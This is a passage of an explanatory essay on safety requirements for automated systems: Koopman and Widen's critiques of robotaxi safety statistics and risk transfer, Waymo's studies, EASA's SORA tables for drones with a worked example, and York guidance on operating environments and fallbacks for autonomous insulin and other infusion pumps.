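Deaths are so rare that even this many miles can't show whether robotaxis cause fewer of them than human drivers do. Koopman and Widen give a US rate of about one death per 74 million miles, so average human drivers would have caused fewer than one death over the distance in the study. A company would need about 222 million miles without a death to be 95% confident of beating that rate, and its software would change many times along the way. When Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies were claiming perhaps one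 to three million miles each. Waymo has since passed 100 million, so Koopman and Widen's statistical objection is now weaker for injuries but still holds for deaths.

Near misses might provide earlier warning. Research that the European Commission presented to the UN drafters in October 2026 tested near-miss measures on recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). When a randomly chosen crash was compared with a stretch of normal driving, the crash scored as riskier about 88% of the time by distance to the vehicle ahead and about 83% of the time by time to collision. These measures are useful, but regulators can't assume they work as well for automated cars, which may crash for different reasons.

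### What an average can hide

Koopman and Widen accept that automated cars should cause less harm than people do, but argue that this isn't enough. The problem is *risk transfer*, in which some people become safer while an identifiable group, often one that gets no benefit from the cars, faces more danger. In one hypothetical case, total deaths fall by half, but everyone killed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who suggested that a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians may be unacceptable, despite saving 900 lives overall.

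Koopman and Widen also argue that a good safety record doesn't excuse breaking the law. A driver who runs a red light while drunk is guilty even after 40 years with a perfect record, and saving many lives doesn't excuse a homicide. They would apply the same rule to a computer driver and hold the manufacturer responsible. If a manufacturer thinks a traffic law is too strict, it should ask the government to change it.

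Waymo's study partly answers the argument about risk transfer, because it reports pedestrians and cyclists separately and both groups were much safer. But smaller groups, such as road workers, blind pedestrians and children at school buses, could each be in more danger while the total for pedestrians falls. If a car rarely meets road workers, it can put them at greater risk for a long time without noticeably affecting the average.

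Checking every small group can produce false alarms. If a regulator tests 20 groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear worse off when none is. The regulator should therefore choose the groups in advance, and investigate any group that appears worse off before concluding that it is.

A harder objection is that protecting every group may cost lives overall. If a company could save 1,000 occupants only by causing 100 more pedestrian deaths, refusing would mean 900 more deaths overall. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that limiting risk transfer may reduce the benefit of the technology. In practice, a company can usually remove the particular danger and keep most of the benefit. Waymo, for example, took its cars off freeways in November 2026 and continued to carry passengers on surface streets. The argument from overall harm is strongest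 against a total ban, and weak as a defence of a fault that the company can avoid by restricting the ODD.

The legal argument is also persuasive for faults that repeat. Human drivers break the law too, and five of them passed the same school bus in Austin as the Waymo did. But those drivers made five separate decisions, whereas one rule in shared software can produce the same violation in thousands of cars. If the only requirement were "fewer injuries than people cause", developers would not detect the fault until children had been hurt. They would detect it much earlier if they also set a requirement on how often the car passes a stopped bus. Developers therefore need a limit on total harm and separate limits on particular violations.

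Koopman and Widen also object to leaving out crashes blamed on someone else. In one of their examples, a robotaxi fleet is hit from behind twice as often as human drivers are, and the company blames the other driver every time. The crashes may still happen because the robotaxis brake unexpectedly. Koopman and Widen want a car to have a lower rate than human drivers both for crashes it causes and for all crashes, and Waymo's study meets the second demand.

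### Matching the human baseline

Any comparison between a robotaxi's safety and that of human drivers depends on which drivers are counted and where they were driving. In Pennsylvania, according to Koopman and Widen, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest. Suppose people drive equal distances on both types and cause one death per unit of distance on the safe roads and five on the dangerous ones, an average of three. A robotaxi that is exactly as dangerous as a human on each type, but does 90% of its driving on the safe one, will average 1.4, so it will appear 53% safer than human drivers even though it is no safer on either type of road.

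The remedy is to weight the human rates by where the automated cars drive. If aᵢ is the share of the automated cars' distance in condition i and hᵢ is the human rate there, the matched baseline is

a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … ,

which in this case is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, and the apparent advantage disappears. Waymo's researchers made an adjustment of this kind for the parts of each city where the cars drove. Weather, time of day and the type of vehicle can matter too, and the more conditions a researcher matches, the less human data there is for each.

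A vehicle's other safety features can distort a comparison with the average car. Koopman and Widen describe a *risk subsidy*, in which a new car has automatic emergency braking that most older cars lack. The braking makes the car so much safer that it is still safer than average even though its computer driver makes it slightly more dangerous. They cite Goodall's analysis, which estimated that, after adjustment, early users of one driver assistance feature had 11% more crashes with the feature on than with it off.

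A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re addressed this by also comparing Waymo's cars with recent models driven by people. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than the recent models, so modern equipment explains little of its advantage. However, these were liability claims, which depend on who was at fault, so they miss some of the crashes that Koopman and Widen want to count.

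The imaginary robotaxi also needs a new baseline if its developers exclude night driving. Their original target was 0.01 injuries per million kilometres, half the human rate of 0.02 for day and night combined. If the human rate is 0.01 by day and about 0.043 by night, the matching daytime target is 0.005. The car's daytime rate is also 0.005, so it just meets the new target, although it would have appeared to be well below the old one.

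Excluding night driving may not make the streets safer either. At night the robotaxi injured 0.03 pedestrians per million kilometres, which missed the developers' target but was about 30% lower than the rate for human drivers. If its passengers drive themselves home after dark instead, more pedestrians will be hurt, even though the robotaxi's own record will improve.

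## The same choices for drones and infusion pumps

Developers who exclude night driving from a robotaxi's operational design domain (ODD) have to work out for themselves how that changes the safety requirement. A drone operator in Europe can look up most of the corresponding answer in official tables. Developers of hospital infusion pumps have no such tables, and the pumps' operating environment consists largely of people at work.

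### How SORA sets a requirement

The drone tables belong to the *Specific Operations Risk Assessment* (SORA), a method for flights that need individual approval but not the full certification of a passenger aircraft. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes the current European edition, version 2.5, in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). This edition allows for drones so automated that no pilot can intervene in flight.

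The drone's operator, not its maker, carries out the assessment, and the overall target is already fixed. Drones must cause fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the limit is one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mainly look out for one another, and one per billion where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. The drafters chose these figures so that drones would put bystanders at no greater risk than crewed aviation does.

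The operator first describes the flight, including the space the drone will normally use, a margin around it for correcting problems, and a buffer on the ground where the drone should come down if it leaves that margin. The operator then reads an initial *ground risk class* from a table, using the most crowded part of the area below. This extract leaves out the largest drones.

| People per km² | Drone up to 1 m across and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
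|---|---|---|---|
| None except those involved in the flight | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Operators may subtract points for measures that make a death less likely, at roughly one point for each tenfold reduction. They also determine an *air risk class*, which ranges from "a", where crewed aircraft almost never fly, to "d", where the drone would often meet them. The class depends on the drone's height, whether controllers manage the airspace, and whether the route is near an airport or over a town.

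The two classes together give a *specific assurance and integrity level* (SAIL) from I to VI.

| Air risk class | Final ground risk class 1 or 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 | Class 6 | Class 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air class a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| Air class b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| Air class c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| Air class d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

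At a higher level, loss of control of the flight must be less frequent, and the operator must provide more proof. Loss of control includes any situation whose outcome "highly relies on providence".

### One drone over farmland and over a town

Suppose a delivery drone is 2.5 metres across, weighs 20 kg and can fly at 30 m/s (108 km/h). One of its two routes crosses large fields with about one small building per square kilometre, and the other crosses a town of houses and low blocks of flats. The air risk classes below are assumptions, because they depend on the local airspace. The other values come from EASA's tables.

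| | Farmland | Town |
|---|---|---|
| People per km² | Under 5 | Under 5,000 |
| Initial ground risk class | 3 | 6 |
| Credit for people being indoors | 0 | −1 |
| Final ground risk class | 3 | 5 |
| Air risk class (assumed) | b | c |
| SAIL | II | IV |

The flight over the town gets a one-point credit because people spend on average no more than about 10% of their time outdoors, and a drone under 25 kg is unlikely to break through a roof. Operators can't claim this credit over open fields, where anyone present has no shelter.

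SORA has 17 safety objectives, on subjects such as maintenance, crew training and bad weather. At SAIL II, the operator must show compliance with 11 of them. Ten of those are required at the lowest strength, for which a declaration is usually enough. At SAIL IV, all 17 apply, none at the lowest strength and four at the highest. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) adds that the agency must verify the drone's design at SAIL IV, whereas national authorities mostly accept the designer's declarations up to SAIL III.

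Two of the objectives concern human error. One requires the drone to protect itself automatically from a pilot's dangerous commands, and the other requires a design that lets people recover safely from mistakes. The operator must show that both are met to fly over the town, but neither to fly over the fields, so the choice of environment also determines how much foreseeable error the designer must address.

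The robotaxi formula e × f × s helps explain the levels. EASA assumes that a crashing drone in this size class endangers an area of about 65 square metres. In a town with 1,500 people per square kilometre, that area contains 0.1 people on average, or 0.01 people outdoors if nine in ten are indoors. SAIL IV corresponds to losing control less than once per 10,000 flight hours. If every loss of control ended in a crash and everyone hit died, the drone would cause about one death per million flight hours, which is the target. With 5,000 people per square kilometre, the top of the same band, it would cause about three deaths. These assumptions are pessimistic, but the calculation shows that the bands are coarse.

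### Changing the level

A parachute alone would leave the town flight at SAIL IV. If it cuts the risk of death by about 90%, the operator can subtract another point, which brings the final ground risk class down to 4, but no flight in air class c can have a SAIL below IV. To reach SAIL III, the operator must also lower the air class to b by flying where or when crewed aircraft are rare. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024) gives the example of flying in busy airport airspace at 3 am.

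The parachute also changes where the drone lands. If the drone loses power at full speed 100 metres up, it travels at most about 135 metres forwards as it falls. Under a parachute that descends at 5 m/s, it takes 20 seconds to land, and a wind of 8 m/s carries it 160 metres. The operator has to redraw the buffer on the ground, and the new buffer may include a more crowded street, which would raise the ground risk class again.

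The starting assumption about air traffic matters just as much. The UK CAA's *Annex C* initially puts uncontrolled airspace in class c, because the operator can't know which light aircraft or rescue helicopters will appear. Operators can argue for a lower class in remote countryside. In the European table, class c would raise the farmland flight from SAIL II to SAIL IV, even though the number of people on the ground is the same.

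Operators must also consider what lies beyond the buffer, which for this drone means everything within 5.4 km, the distance it could fly in three minutes at full speed. The farmland flight normally needs only the weakest grade of *containment*, the measures that stop a drone from flying away. If 50,000 people gather for a festival within a kilometre of the route, the flight needs the strongest grade, and EASA has to verify the design. The town flight would need only the weakest grade beside the same festival, because a drone that meets SAIL IV is already much less likely to go out of control.

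*BCN Drone Center Secures Spain’s First SAIL III Authorization for Urban BVLOS* (sUAS News, 2026) is a Spanish operator's announcement that it won approval for urban deliveries beyond the pilot's sight, after nearly a year of work with the regulator and the drone's maker. The company expects to begin with medical deliveries in southern Catalonia. SAIL III appears in the table only for a final ground risk class of 4 with air class a or b. The drone in the example starts at 6 over a town, so it would need two points of credit to qualify, perhaps one for people being indoors and one for a parachute.

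### Why cars have no such table

The UN rules of June 2026 require a car manufacturer to describe the ODD and to argue in a safety case that the remaining risk is reasonable, but no table connects the two. A robotaxi developer who adds a town therefore has to derive a new requirement and defend it, whereas a drone operator who moves a route from fields to a town can look up which extra evidence the authorities will want.

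One reason is that the danger from a falling drone is simpler than the danger from a car. It depends mainly on the drone's size and the number of people below, and hardly at all on what they are doing. Cars mostly harm people through interactions, such as a child stepping into the road or another driver running a red light. Population density predicts this harm poorly, since a crowded shopping street with slow traffic may be safer than an empty country road with fast traffic.

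SORA is also simple because it leaves a lot out. It counts deaths but not injuries, and only among people who aren't involved in the flight. It does not yet cover collisions between two drones. EASA removed JARUS's detailed cybersecurity requirements because it considered them disproportionate, although it recommends a vulnerability assessment above SAIL III. The population maps can also be wrong, since a census may record a shopping centre as empty because nobody lives there.

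Regulators could still use explicit tables for some road hazards. For example, a table could give the minimum distance at which a car must detect a pedestrian for each speed limit and road surface. A table for junctions would be much harder to write.

### Work as imagined and work as done

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's bloodstream at a controlled rate. A nurse normally sets the rate, but an autonomous pump would adjust it itself. University of York's *1.1.3 Defining the operating environment*, guidance from a project on such pumps, warns that even autonomous systems in hospitals will probably interact a lot with people.

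The guidance distinguishes *work as imagined*, what people should do in principle, from *work as done*, what they do in practice. It advises designers to base their scenarios on work as done. They should find out who does what and in which order, what information each person needs, how people communicate, and what else they are doing at the same time. The scenarios should cover emergencies and maintenance as well as routine care.

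In this invented example, a pump's objective is to keep a patient's blood glucose between 6 and 10 millimoles per litre (mmol/L). It delivers insulin, which lowers glucose, while the patient receives liquid food through a tube. Under the hospital's procedure, a nurse who stops the feed also pauses the insulin, and tells the next nurse about both at the end of the shift. In practice, a nurse stops the feed to change the bag just before handover, gets called to another bed, and forgets to mention it. The next nurse notices an hour later that the feed has stopped.

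Suppose glucose falls by 3 mmol/L an hour while the feed is off, and insulin continues to act for 20 minutes after the pump stops. If the pump receives hourly readings and the last one before the feed stopped was 7, it keeps delivering insulin until the next reading. That reading is 4, which is already too low, and glucose then falls to 3 even if the pump stops at once. With a reading every 15 minutes, the pump could detect the fall after two readings and stop at 5.5, and glucose would then fall to about 4.5.

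The objective "keep blood glucose in range" is therefore not enough for the developers to decide how often the pump has to measure. That depends on how long feeds actually stay off, which they can learn only by watching what happens on wards.

They might respond by telling nurses to take a reading every 15 minutes. But a nurse with six such patients couldn't follow this instruction, because 24 readings an hour, at two minutes each, would take up 48 minutes of every hour. The pump needs a sensor that measures glucose automatically, or one that detects whether the feed is running.

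York gives the example of a pump that has to involve a nurse when a patient unexpectedly deteriorates. The nurse may be helping to resuscitate the patient and have no time to confirm a dose. Waymo's cars had a similar problem during the San Francisco power cut, which both made them need help and kept staff too busy to give it. The pump's readings may also be less reliable, because poor circulation can distort a fingertip sample. Doctors may decide that glucose matters less than blood pressure for the next hour, so the pump needs a quick way to accept a new objective.

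York suggests two methods for studying such work. One, *hierarchical task analysis*, divides a goal into smaller ones and states the order in which people carry them out. The plan for a handover might be to check the feed and the insulin line in either order, then brief the next nurse, and to start again if an alarm interrupts. Writing out the plan could reveal that nobody has to confirm that the feed has restarted.

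The *functional resonance analysis method* examines how each activity varies from day to day and how these variations combine. A feed restarted 20 minutes late, a late reading or a rushed handover may do no harm alone, but all three on the same evening may endanger the patient. Developers of a glucose pump would probably want to use this method together with the previous one, which can miss harmful combinations, because functional resonance analysis may not show exactly which step is missing.

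### Misuse on a busy ward

To predict misuse, developers can ask where the pump gets in the way of a nurse's other work.

| What tempts the nurse | Predictable misuse | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm that is usually false | Silences it without checking the patient | Reduce false alarms; sound it again if glucose keeps falling |
| A request for a reading during a busy round | Enters the previous figure again | Take readings directly from the sensor |
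| A dose limit that delays urgent treatment | Switches to manual control and forgets to switch back | Display the mode clearly; send a reminder after a set time |
| A shortage of pumps | Moves the pump to another patient with the old settings | Require the new patient's identity before starting |

These are predictions, so developers should check them against ward observations and incident reports before deciding which matter most. They should also be slow to blame the nurse. If most nurses on a ward use the same shortcut, it is part of how the work is actually done, and developers should design for it even if the manual forbids it.

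### What changes away from the road

Objectives, hazards, safety requirements and foreseeable misuse mean the same for all these machines, but the ODD needs some adaptation. A drone's ODD includes the ground where it might fall. A pump's includes the patient's condition, so a change in that condition can take the pump outside its ODD even if the patient stays in bed.

Drones and infusion pumps also need different arguments for what level of risk is acceptable. People under a drone's route usually gain nothing from the flight, so SORA limits the danger to them. A patient bears the pump's risks but also receives its benefits, and an overcautious pump that lets glucose run high harms that same patient.

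The minimal risk condition transfers least well, because SAE defines it as a stable, stopped state, and a drone must come down somewhere. While its crew still have control, they use *contingency procedures* to return it to its route or land it safely. If they lose control, they use *emergency procedures* to limit the harm, which may include deliberately ending the flight over an empty field before the drone reaches a town.

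A pump can stop easily, but the effect depends on the drug.

| Drug | If the pump stops | If it continues at the last dose | Reasonable default when the pump can't judge the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | Glucose rises over hours | Glucose may become dangerously low within an hour | Stop and call a nurse |
| Morphine, for pain | Pain returns | Breathing may slow or stop | Stop and call a nurse |
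| Noradrenaline, which supports blood pressure in very ill patients | Blood pressure may collapse within minutes | Blood pressure may drift too high or too low | Continue and call a nurse urgently |

The same pump may deliver any of these drugs, so its developers have to specify a fallback for each drug rather than one for the whole pump. They also have to make sure the pump has the right drug on record, because the fallback that protects a patient on noradrenaline could kill a patient on morphine.
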